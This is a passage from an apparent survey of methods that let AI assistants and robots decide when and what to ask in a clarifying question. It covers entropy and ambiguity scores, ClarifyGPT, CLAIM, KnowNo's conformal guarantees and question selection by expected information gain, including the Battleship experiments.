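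The part of the entropy due to ambiguity is the entropy of all the answers together minus the average entropy within each version. This calculation applies the formula for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The methods treat the following four situations very differently.

| What the model knows | Entropy over imagined replies | Entropy over answers | Part due to ambiguity | Value of asking |
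|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer to each reading, and they differ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| One answer that is right for both readings | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two equally likely names, the same two for either reading | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 |
| Two equally likely names for each reading, four in all | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.25 |

Intent-Sim's score is the same in every row. Entropy over answers is highest in the last row, where a question is worth only half as much as in the first. Input clarification ensembling correctly gives zero wherever asking is useless. But it gives one bit in both the first and last rows, because it doesn't account for the model still being wrong half the time in the last row after the user replies.

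Hou and colleagues tested how well the scores of GPT-3.5 could pick out the ambiguous questions in a random sample of 200 from AmbigQA. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. It was 0.671 when a small open model, which they had trained for the purpose, wrote the clarifications. When they substituted the annotators' own clarifications, it rose to 0.898. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the list of readings, not from the arithmetic. (These AUROCs measure agreement with labels of ambiguity, so they are not comparable with Zhang and Choi's, which concern whether clarification improved the output.)

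On a second dataset, whose instructions Hou and colleagues had made ambiguous in obvious ways, the method scored 0.813, rising to 0.967 with the true clarifications. AmbigQA is harder because some of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

The advantage over semantic entropy has not held up well with other models. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, repeated the AmbigQA comparison with GPT-4 and found AUROCs of 0.607 for input clarification ensembling and 0.572 for semantic entropy. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, on the inference dataset that Zhang and Choi had used, semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.576 against 0.554, though neither score is much better than chance.

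Lee and colleagues propose a refinement, ShaQ, that also estimates which words cause the ambiguity. In one of their examples, a man in a suit enters a bank, and the question is whether he wanted to deposit something. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river. But once the assistant learns that he is a bank robber, the river is no longer plausible. So how much uncertainty "the bank" adds depends on what the user has already explained. ShaQ considers every order in which the user could clarify the ambiguous phrases and averages how much clarifying each phrase lowers the entropy. This average is called the Shapley value, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly.

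ShaQ reached an AUROC of 0.658 on AmbigQA and 0.777 on the inference dataset. It didn't lead in every test, though. In one that used answers from GPT-5.4 mini, input clarification ensembling scored slightly higher, 0.646 to 0.636. The word-by-word scores can also hint at what to ask, which a single number can't.

### ClarifyGPT: programs that behave differently

When different readings of a request are written as programs, running them can show whether the readings differ, without a second model to judge meanings. If two programs return different results for the same input, they do different things, however similar their code looks. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this test to decide when a coding assistant should ask about a request such as "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order.

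ClarifyGPT first has the model write a few test inputs, emphasizing difficult and unusual cases. A simple program creates more inputs by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The model then writes several candidate programs, and ClarifyGPT runs them all on the same inputs. If all the programs give the same results, it returns one of them. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their results and shows the model one from each group. The model works out how these programs differ, writes questions for the user, and uses the original request and the user's answers to write a final program. In the sorting example, ClarifyGPT asked only about the order. GPT-Engineer, a tool that always asks questions, asked five, including which programming language to use, although the request already contained Python code.

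Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. It flagged 140 of them, about a third, and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with at least three years of Python experience answered the questions, three for each problem. The share of problems that GPT-4 solved on the first attempt rose from 70.96% to 80.80%. On the same problems with a stricter set of tests, it rose from 51.52% to 60.19%.

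The first of these improvements amounts to about 42 more solved problems. That is about 0.3 for each of the 140 interruptions, or about 0.1 for each of the roughly 400 questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long a programmer takes to answer three questions and how long they would take to find and fix the mistake in a wrong program.

But the people answering the questions were given test cases, which real users may not have. The questionnaires included these tests and their expected results to convey what each problem's author wanted, and the final program had to pass the same tests. The answers could therefore include details that were missing from the original request. A fair comparison would give GPT-4 the same test cases without any questions, to show how much of the improvement came from asking, but Mu and colleagues did not report one.

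ClarifyGPT also reports a larger test in which a language model with access to the test cases played the user. Across four sets of problems, ClarifyGPT raised GPT-4's average from 68.02% to 75.75%, while GPT-Engineer reached only 69.94%. Without the worked examples in its prompts, ClarifyGPT's average fell to 68.59%. Detecting a disagreement apparently helped little unless the model could also ask a useful question about it.

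Candidate programs can also produce different results because one has a bug. ClarifyGPT treats both bugs and misreadings of the request as signs of ambiguity, so it asks the user for clarification even when the answer can't fix the problem. It asks a question if two programs differ on a single input, however unusual. The method doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, or that return no result to compare.

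### CLAIM: five models instead of one

Many requests have no short answer or program to compare. For example, "Recommend some coffee shops" leaves out the city, the budget and the purpose, but a model will produce a list anyway. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) applies the sampling idea to such open requests, but draws one answer from each of five different models. It converts the answers into vectors representing their meaning, groups similar ones and computes the entropy.

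The entropy threshold for asking is 0.45. Yang and colleagues use natural logarithms, so a split of 4 to 1 scores about 0.50, equal to the 0.72 bits of an 8 to 2 split. The entropy test therefore leads to a question unless all five models agree.

A single model with a strong preference for one reading may repeat it in every sample, so sampling from several models can catch ambiguity that sampling from one misses. In CLAMBER, where half the requests need clarification, repeated samples from one model flagged 31% of the requests, and single answers from five models flagged 61%. In IN3, a set of vague task instructions, the figures were 34% and 73%, and 88% needed clarification. But the extra flags can be wrong, because models may also disagree when they know different things. On a third test set, the five models flagged 78% of the requests when only 62% needed a question.

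Yang and colleagues combined an entropy test with a language model's separate judgment of whether each request lacked essential information, and a second model settled any conflict. The entropy test and the first model disagreed on 52% of the roughly 10,000 requests in the training data. That is about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would disagree, so the two signals can hardly be measuring the same thing.

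When a request needs a clarifying question, the method drafts three candidates and one imagined reply to each. The five models answer the request again with each reply added, and the method keeps the question whose reply lowers the entropy most. This resembles expected information gain, but it uses one reply per question instead of averaging over the possible replies, so it can choose a question whose imagined reply happens to lower the entropy more than most replies would.

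The whole procedure takes up to 25 model calls for one request, which is too many for everyday use. Yang and colleagues ran it once to label training data, then trained a single 8-billion-parameter model to make the decision in one call. They compared its decisions with the labels in the three test sets.

| Accuracy in deciding whether to ask | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model | 61.4% | 78.7% | 54.9% |
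| Trained on entropy labels only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| The full procedure, without training | 72.0% | 85.2% | 59.6% |
| CLAIM, the final trained model | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |
| Always asking | 61.9% | 88.0% | 50.0% |

The last row, calculated from the share of requests that need clarification, gives a point of comparison for the results. On IN3, a program that asked every time would slightly beat CLAIM. On CLAMBER, the model trained on entropy labels alone did worse than a coin toss. CLAIM's clearest success was on ClariLM-test.

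Selecting questions by the fall in entropy made a larger difference. On ClariLM-test, the version of the trained model with this selection asked about the right missing detail 55% of the time, compared with 43% for the version without it. Unlike the tests of Intent-Sim and ClarifyGPT, these tests compare decisions and questions with labels, so they don't measure whether the user ended up with a better answer.

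### When the samples agree

Agreement can mean that a request is clear, or that the model has missed a reading. The imagined replies that Zhang and Choi print for "There, on the trunk" all concern cars or storage chests, and none mentions a tree or an elephant. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, found that models translating ambiguous requests into database queries also typically produce only the readings they are biased toward. Saparina and Lapata therefore use a second model to add readings missing from the first set.

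More samples help only if the model gives the missing reading a reasonable probability. A reading with a probability of 10% will be absent from all ten samples about 35% of the time. If sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces that probability to 1.2%, as it would for a choice between two words, the reading will be absent 88% of the time. When it is absent, the score is zero. But if acting on the usual reading were worth 1 when right and −10 when wrong, as with the non-refundable ticket, a reliable answer to a clarifying question would still be worth 1.1.

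Even a complete list of the possible readings of a request doesn't show how much the differences between them matter. ClarifyGPT would interrupt a programmer because two sorting programs handle an empty list differently, although the programmer may never sort an empty list. The entropy would be the same if the programs were split in the same way over which customer records to delete, where a wrong guess could do more harm.

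The groups contain more useful information than the entropy computed from them, because each group's share of the samples can serve as the probability of that reading when calculating the value of information. If a right act is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a reliable answer to a clarifying question is worth 0.4 when the samples split 6 to 4 and 0.2 when they split 8 to 2. If a wrong act is instead worth −10, the answer in the 8-to-2 case is worth 2.2. Sampling doesn't estimate how bad a wrong act would be, so that value has to come from elsewhere.

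## KnowNo: asking for help with a guaranteed success rate

CLAIM asks when its entropy score passes 0.45, but a user can't tell from that number how often the assistant will get things wrong. KnowNo, a robotics method from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, lets the user set an acceptable failure rate, such as 15%, then uses past examples to work out how plausible an option must be to stay in consideration.

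### Four options and a fifth

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and has the model choose the letter of the correct option. The probabilities the model assigns to the five letters serve as the robot's belief about which option is correct.

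Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer options. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a longer description of an equally good step gets a lower score. In tests with vague numbers such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length, the robot asked for help every time when it scored whole sentences and 79% of the time when it scored letters.

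KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one.

### Where the cutoff comes from

The cutoff comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed. It needs a set of calibration examples, which are past requests with the correct option marked. (The name is confusing, because the method doesn't require the model to be calibrated in the sense of giving accurate probabilities.) Each example gets a score:

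score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct option

A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely. Suppose nine examples have these scores, in increasing order:

0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.65, 0.90

For N examples and a permitted error rate ε, the cutoff is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, when the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. With nine examples and an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth smallest score, 0.65. For a new request, the robot keeps every option that scores 0.65 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.35. If the plastic bowl gets a probability of 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.38, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If one option gets 0.90, the robot keeps only that option and acts. If no option reaches 0.35, the robot keeps none, and the person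 can only stop the robot.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new request comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. In eight of those places, it is no higher than the cutoff, so the right option stays in the set at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model gives the right options low probabilities, which loosens the cutoff and makes the robot ask more often.

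Stricter targets need more examples. With a 10% target, the cutoff here would be the ninth score, and the robot would keep any option with a probability of at least 0.10. With a 5% target, the cutoff would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot would have to keep every option. Avoiding this at 5% takes at least 19 examples.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only nine examples, about 7% of sets would give a cutoff that keeps the right option less than 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore use 400 examples and a stricter setting, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. To guarantee an error rate of at most 15%, they have to calibrate for about 11%.

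A guarantee for each step is not enough for a long task. A robot that keeps the right option 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps gets through all ten only 60% of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole run as one example and score it by its worst step, the one where the correct option had the lowest probability. If that step passes the cutoff, every other step does too, so the guarantee covers the run. Longer runs have more chances of a bad step, which lowers the cutoff, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions at every step.

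### Robots at a table and in a kitchen

The main comparison was with Simple Set, which uses the model's raw probabilities and adds options, starting with the most likely, until they total the target success rate. In a simulation with blocks and bowls, KnowNo came closest to its 85% target across three kinds of ambiguity. It needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate. KnowNo asked for help 18% of the time when instructions used an unusual word for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and 69% of the time when they left out a direction, as in "next to the bowl".

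Ren and colleagues then ran tests on real robots. One robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes. It knew only some of those tastes and could ask, for example, whether the person liked peanut butter. Another fetched and put away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted Simple Set until it planned as successfully as KnowNo, so they could directly compare how much help each method used.

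| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

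In the kitchen, each request for help added about 0.37 completed tasks, compared with 0.30 for Simple Set. Both are well above the 0.1 penalty for a question in the booking example. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often a robot asks. The kitchen robot asked for help on about two-thirds of its tasks, and the food-sorting robot asked at least once in 92% of its runs.

The kitchen robot also missed its target for completed tasks, because only about 86% of its actions succeeded. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers faithfully.

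A weaker model needs more help to produce correct plans. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E, regardless of their content. In the kitchen test, which was run without the robot, 87% of its plans were still correct, but it needed help with 86% of the tasks.

### Making the set into a question

A chatbot can use the same set to write its question. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2024) applies this to chatbots that sort each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as the 77 in a collection of banking questions. If the conformal set holds one intent, the chatbot goes ahead. If it holds two to seven, a language model turns them into a question. If it holds more than seven, the chatbot asks the customer to rephrase or passes the conversation to a member of staff. The limit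 of seven comes from George Miller's 1956 paper on how much people can hold in mind at once.

| Test set | Target | Right intent in the set | No question needed | Average options in a question | Rejected as too ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance (ACID) | 98% | 98% | 87% | 3.0 | 3% |
| Banking (B77) | 97% | 98% | 73% | 2.8 | 4% |
| General requests (HWU64) | 95% | 95% | 82% | 2.8 | 1% |
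| Messages to a Dutch bank | 90% | 91% | 25% | 3.5 | 11% |

The second and third figures in each row exclude the rejected messages. Always listing the five most likely intents also met every target, but it required asking every customer a question.

The Dutch messages, which came from a real company, were much harder than the public collections. A chatbot that always chose a single intent was right 70% of the time. The conformal set included the right intent for about 81% of all messages, counting rejected messages as failures, but two thirds of the messages led to a question. Den Hengst and colleagues did not thoroughly test the wording of these questions or try them on customers. If the language model drops an option while writing the question, the guarantee no longer covers what the customer sees.

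### A promise about the average request

Suppose 80 of 100 requests are clear and 20 are ambiguous. If the robot keeps the right option for all the clear requests but only five of the ambiguous ones, it meets an 85% target while failing on three quarters of the requests where a clarifying question matters most.

Ren and colleagues give an example of this. A person asked the kitchen robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask which ones the person meant. The trial counted as a success because the person happened to want that option. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

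Setting a separate cutoff for each kind of request makes the average less misleading. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) studies image search in which the user provides an example image and describes what to change. It sets one cutoff for each type of query because a single cutoff served some types better than others. This requires enough calibration examples of every type, and requests within a type can still differ. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that even two phrasings of the same request can produce different sets while the average guarantee holds, so one phrasing might lead to a question and the other to an action.

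The examples also have to resemble the requests that come later. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, a program drew the examples and the later requests from the same distribution, and for a vague request such as "Put the Coke in the drawer" it picked the intended drawer at random. Real households have habits, so their choices would not be random, and only someone who knows what the user meant can label the correct option for an ambiguous request. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the usual guarantee may fail when the correct label is ambiguous. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect examples from its own user, who would state their intentions during a trial period. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

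The guarantee limits the number of errors but doesn't account for how serious each one is, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a Coke in the wrong drawer.

### When the right option is missing

No cutoff can keep an option that the model never listed. KnowNo handles this with its fifth option, "an option not listed here." If the set includes that option and it is correct, the person tells the robot what to do. Methods that build their sets only from sampled answers lack this fallback. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, proves that their coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, can't exceed the share in which the model sampled that answer. If the model samples the right answer for only 40% of questions, these methods can't reach a 90% target.

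Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the right answer would be among the samples. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, average coverage was 0.65 overall and 0.74 for the questions the classifier picked out. An assistant could use such a prediction to recognise when its own guesses are a poor basis for a clarifying question.

A robot may also list the right action but be unable to perform it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot samples ten movements, predicts their results and describes them in words. A model then chooses among the descriptions and "none of the above". If several descriptions stay in the set, the robot asks what the user wants. If only "none of the above" stays, it asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction, which takes the person more effort than answering a question.

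Yuan and colleagues also deal with lucky guesses like the one about the soda. Their calibration examples mark every acceptable reading of an ambiguous instruction, and the robot's set has to include all of them. If the set includes only one of two plausible drawers, that counts as a failure, even if the user wanted that drawer.

### Fewer questions for the same guarantee

The guarantee holds for any model, so the benefit of better probabilities is smaller sets. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that KnowNo asked far too often about clear instructions, and that improving the model's reasoning about ambiguity before applying the cutoff reduced these unnecessary questions. *LBAP* (2024) adds an estimate of whether the robot can carry out each option.

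More reasoning doesn't always help. When Yuan and colleagues had a model reason step by step before giving its probabilities, it saw ambiguity almost everywhere, and in some versions the robot asked about nearly every request. They did better by having the model list the user's possible intents first:

p(option) = Σ b(θ) · p(option given θ), summed over the intents θ

For example, a user asks for a block to go in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten sampled movements put it in the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole. If it first estimates a 0.1 probability that the user is left-handed, it also gives "none of the above" a probability of about 0.1. The version with this extra step met the 85% target with fewer questions, though the tests used only 40 requests per task. In the two tests on a real robot, clarification raised success on ambiguous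 instructions by 15 percentage points, or three trials in 20, over the same system without it.

Another approach trains the model to produce smaller sets. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) adds a penalty during training whenever a wrong option passes the cutoff along with the right one. With a 95% target, a small model steering an agent around a walled grid of objects needed help at 100% of steps before training, 12.7% after ordinary training and 9.7% with the penalty. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the task. The missions were unambiguous, such as "pick up the yellow ball", so the help was about which way to turn rather than what the person wanted. Like entropy over answers, a conformal set doesn't separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about how to do the task.

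The trained model also completed 98.7% of missions correctly, well above its target, which suggests it asked more than it needed to. When Wang and colleagues changed the layout and objects without collecting new calibration examples, it still completed 98.1% of 80 missions correctly, although the proof no longer applied.

KnowNo's theory aims to minimise the average number of options in a set, but this doesn't necessarily minimise how often the robot asks for help, because a set of two and a set of five both lead to one question. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, minimise the requests directly. They run a robot on complete calibration tasks at many thresholds, count the failures, and discard each threshold unless the results are strong evidence that its failure rate is within the limit. Of the thresholds that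 remain, they choose the one with the fewest requests. If the limit is 20%, for instance, 20 runs without a failure are strong evidence, because a robot with a true failure rate of 20% would achieve this only 1.2% of the time. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so each needs stronger evidence.

This counts movement failures as well as planning failures, so it covers the gap KnowNo left in the kitchen. In simulation, it raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over the same kind of robot without help, and met the target in most settings. But each calibration task has to be run once for every threshold, which is far more practical in a simulator than with a person standing by to help.

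All these methods use the set to decide whether to ask, and most then offer its contents as a list. A list works for two drawers or three banking services, but an image search can leave dozens of candidates. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* therefore uses the size of the set only to decide whether to ask, and chooses the question by expected information gain.

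## Battleship: choosing questions by expected information gain

When a request has many plausible readings, an assistant has to decide whether to ask a question and which one to ask. It can rank questions by expected information gain (EIG), the average reduction in entropy from an answer, without assigning a value to any outcome. Much of the research on EIG uses guessing games, where a program can list the possibilities and calculate how much each question would narrow them down.

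### Splitting eight candidates

Suppose eight intents are equally likely, which gives an entropy of 3 bits, and the assistant can ask only yes-or-no questions. If the true answer is "yes" for four of the intents and "no" for the other four, either reply leaves four candidates and 2 bits of entropy. The EIG is therefore 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no question can yield. A question that singles out one candidate does worse. One time in eight, the user says "yes" and settles the matter, but otherwise seven candidates remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits:

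EIG = 3 − (1/8 × 0 + 7/8 × 2.81) = 0.54 bits

Mistaken answers lower both figures. Let p be the probability that the true answer is "yes" and ε the chance that the user gives the wrong answer. Then

EIG = h(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − h(ε)

where h(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability x. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty about what it will hear. The second is the part of that uncertainty that comes from mistakes and reveals nothing about the intent. If 10% of answers are wrong, h(ε) is 0.47 bits. The even split then yields only 0.53 bits, slightly less than the 1-to-7 split with reliable answers, and the 1-to-7 split yields 0.25.

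Because replies can be mistaken, the assistant should also lower the probability of candidates that don't fit a reply, without discarding them. After a "yes" to the evenly split question, the four candidates that fit should rise from a probability of 0.125 to 0.225 each, and the other four should fall to 0.025 each. If the assistant instead discarded the candidates that didn't fit each reply, it would have one candidate left after three even splits, but all three replies would be correct only 73% of the time.

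### Captain and Spotter

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) adapts the game Battleship for two partners. Four ships, each two to five squares long, are hidden on a board of 64 squares. The Captain sees only the squares uncovered so far and has 40 shots to find every ship. The Captain can also ask up to 15 questions per game of the Spotter, who sees the whole board. The Spotter may answer only "yes" or "no", since otherwise the Captain could ask where all the ships are.

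When a language model plays the Captain with EIG, it proposes up to ten questions in plain English, such as "Is there a ship in column 5?" A model translates each question into a short Python program that examines a board and returns true or false. There are about a billion possible boards, too many to run every program on, so the software randomly samples complete boards that obey the rules. It gives them equal weight at the start and drops any that conflict with the squares uncovered so far. In the formula, p is the total weight of the boards on which a question's program returns true. The software asks the question with the highest EIG. After the Spotter answers, it multiplies the weight of each board that fits the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

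This 10% allowance covers both translation errors and Spotter errors. One of the published programs checks column 5 when the question is about row E. Some questions are ambiguous. When one Captain asked whether the red ship was close to the green one, the human Spotter said no, but the researchers' annotators all thought the right answer was yes. A false answer can even help. One Spotter wrongly said the orange ship was vertical, which led the Captain to fire at a square that held part of the green ship.

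A single error rate is a rough approximation. In a separate test on questions that people had asked, GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of those that depended only on the board and 88% of those that were vague, ambiguous or dependent on earlier turns. At these rates, an evenly split question of the first kind would yield 0.86 bits and one of the second kind 0.48, but a fixed ε gives both the same value.

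*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) avoids a fixed rate by having the language model estimate how likely each answer would be if a given candidate were the right one. In its example game, the goal is to guess a famous person. The model can't predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, so the answer's entropy is 0.89 bits. But the entropy would still be 0.88 bits if the person's identity were given, so the EIG is only 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European has an EIG of 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits.

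### Whether to ask or shoot

EIG chooses the Captain's question but doesn't decide whether to ask it. For that, the software finds the square most likely to hold a ship, then works out how good the best shot would be after each possible answer. It asks if

0.95 × expected chance of a hit after the answer > chance of a hit now

Suppose the best square has a 40% chance of holding a ship, and an answer would raise this to 50% on average. The left side is then 0.475, so the Captain asks. If the two chances were 80% and 83%, the left side would be 0.79 and the Captain would shoot. This calculates the value of information (VoI), with a hit worth 1 and the factor of 0.95 acting as a small penalty for asking. It covers only the next shot, because planning a whole game would take far too much computation.

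Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people, who played 126 games in pairs. Each version of the language-model Captain played 54 games on the same 18 boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The F1 score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and a perfect game scores 1.

| Captain | EIG per question (bits) | Questions per game | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
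| People | 0.35 | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Program that never asks and shoots at the likeliest square | – | 0 | 0.614 |
| Llama 4 Scout, unaided | 0.24 | 14.9 | 0.367 |
| Llama 4 Scout, questions chosen by EIG | 0.47 | 14.8 | 0.393 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shots chosen from the sampled boards | 0.27 | 14.3 | 0.685 |
| Llama 4 Scout, both | 0.48 | 13.9 | 0.741 |
| Llama 4 Scout, both and the rule for asking or shooting | 0.49 | 15.0 | 0.764 |
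| GPT-5, unaided | 0.47 | 8.0 | 0.716 |
| GPT-5, questions and shots both chosen this way | 0.50 | 7.2 | 0.722 |

Choosing questions by expected information gain nearly doubled the expected information from each question asked by Llama 4 Scout, a cheap open model. It also almost eliminated questions with no information value, which had made up 18.5% of the total. But the F1 score rose by only 0.026, because the model was bad at turning answers into shots. Letting the software choose the shots raised the score by 0.318, even with the model's original questions. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, gaining 0.021 from the change in questions and 0.277 from the change in shots.

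The program that asked no questions did as well as the people, who asked about eight per game. The answers they got seem only to have made up for their less careful shooting. Pairs who asked more questions scored higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because careful players both ask more and aim better.

The same program also provides a baseline for estimating how much the questions helped. It took 28.8 shots per game, while Llama 4 Scout took 21.7 when the software chose both its questions and its shots, so Scout's 13.9 questions saved about half a shot each. That is worthwhile in this game, where questions carry no penalty up to the limit, but it wouldn't be if answering a question were as burdensome as wasting a shot. The rule for choosing between asking and shooting spread the questions over the game but still used nearly all 15.

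With all three methods, Llama 4 Scout beat people in 82% of comparisons on the same board and unaided GPT-5 in 67%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $143.83 for GPT-5. The comparison with people slightly favours the model, because human Spotters answered 92.5% of questions correctly, while GPT-5 as Spotter answered about 94% correctly.

### Candidates written by a language model

The rules of Battleship define every possible board, but no rules define everything a user might want. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied information gain to 20 Questions, medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 20 Questions and programming, and *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied it to plain-language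 requests for data. The three papers differ in how they obtain candidates and predict answers.

| Method and task | Candidates | Weights | How it predicts each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand and colleagues, Battleship | boards drawn from the rules | updated after every answer | runs a program on each board |
| Hu and colleagues, all tasks | a given list, or one the model writes | equal | a model sorts the list into "yes" and "no" |
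| Kobalczyk and colleagues, 20 Questions | 20 animals the model names | equal | the model answers for each animal |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues, programming | programs the model writes | equal | runs each program |
| Qiu and colleagues, databases | database queries the model writes | the model's own probabilities | compares the text of the queries |

All of these methods except the Battleship method treat the user's answer as correct and remove the candidates that conflict with it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem in medicine, because a patient without a fever may still have Covid.

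Their method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, looks up to three questions ahead. For each candidate question, the model writes follow-up questions for both a "yes" and a "no", and the score adds up the information gained along these branches. The score also penalises uneven splits more heavily than EIG does, because Hu and colleagues found the differences in EIG between questions too small to guide the choice well. When GPT-4 had a list of the possible items, the method raised its success rate at 20 Questions from 50.5% to 71.2%. These results are for 2024 models, which needed more help with planning than current ones.

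For 20 Questions, Kobalczyk and colleagues had a model name 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and propose five questions. The model then answered every question for every animal, and the software asked the question that split the animals most evenly. As the game went on, the model more often named animals that contradicted earlier answers, so it had to check its list and replace them. To test whether questions chosen using such small samples worked more widely, the researchers applied them to a separate list of 500 animals. They ruled out more of these animals than questions the model picked unaided.

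Programs are easier to check because a computer can run them. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function to search for an item in a list. One candidate program returns true or false, and another returns a list of all the item's positions. The other two return its first position, but if the item is missing, one returns nothing and the other stops with an error. Suppose all four are equally likely and the assistant asks what the function should return for an item that occurs twice. Two programs give the same result and the other two each give a different one, so the EIG is 1.5 bits. If the assistant asks about a missing item instead, all four behave differently, so the EIG is 2 bits, enough to identify the right program.

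ClarifyGPT also runs programs on test inputs, but only to detect whether they disagree. Kobalczyk and colleagues use the pattern of disagreement to choose which input to ask about. Across 48 problems from two collections, programs written after four such questions passed more hidden tests than programs written after four questions the model chose unaided. The advantage was smaller for stronger models. Open-ended questions helped more than yes-or-no questions, but they take more thought for a user to answer. The experiment didn't measure that effort, because it counted every question equally and took the answers from a correct program.

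Qiu and colleagues have a model write several candidate SQL database queries and give each a probability. Each difference between the queries is a possible question. The researchers tested the method on 290 requests for which the model gave no query a probability of 0.7 or more. After clarification, 76.6% of the queries returned the right data, compared with 73.4% when questions were ranked without using the probabilities, a difference of about nine requests.

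Using the model's probabilities helped here, but in the animal game it did clearly worse than equal weights. This is probably because the researchers chose the animals arbitrarily, whereas the interpretation of a database request that a model rates most likely is often what the user meant. Equal weights are safer when the model's probabilities are a poor guide to what the user wants, but they discard useful evidence when those probabilities are a good guide.

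### What information gain leaves out

In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, an important question and a trivial one have the same EIG. A user asks for a list of employees in sales "who joined after 2020". The model writes four queries, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. They differ over whether to include people who joined during 2020, whether to show every column or only names and ID numbers, and whether to include the marketing department. The probabilities split 0.6 to 0.4 over the dates and again over the columns, so each question has an EIG of 0.97 bits. But getting the dates wrong would produce a list of the wrong people, while extra columns would only make the list untidy.

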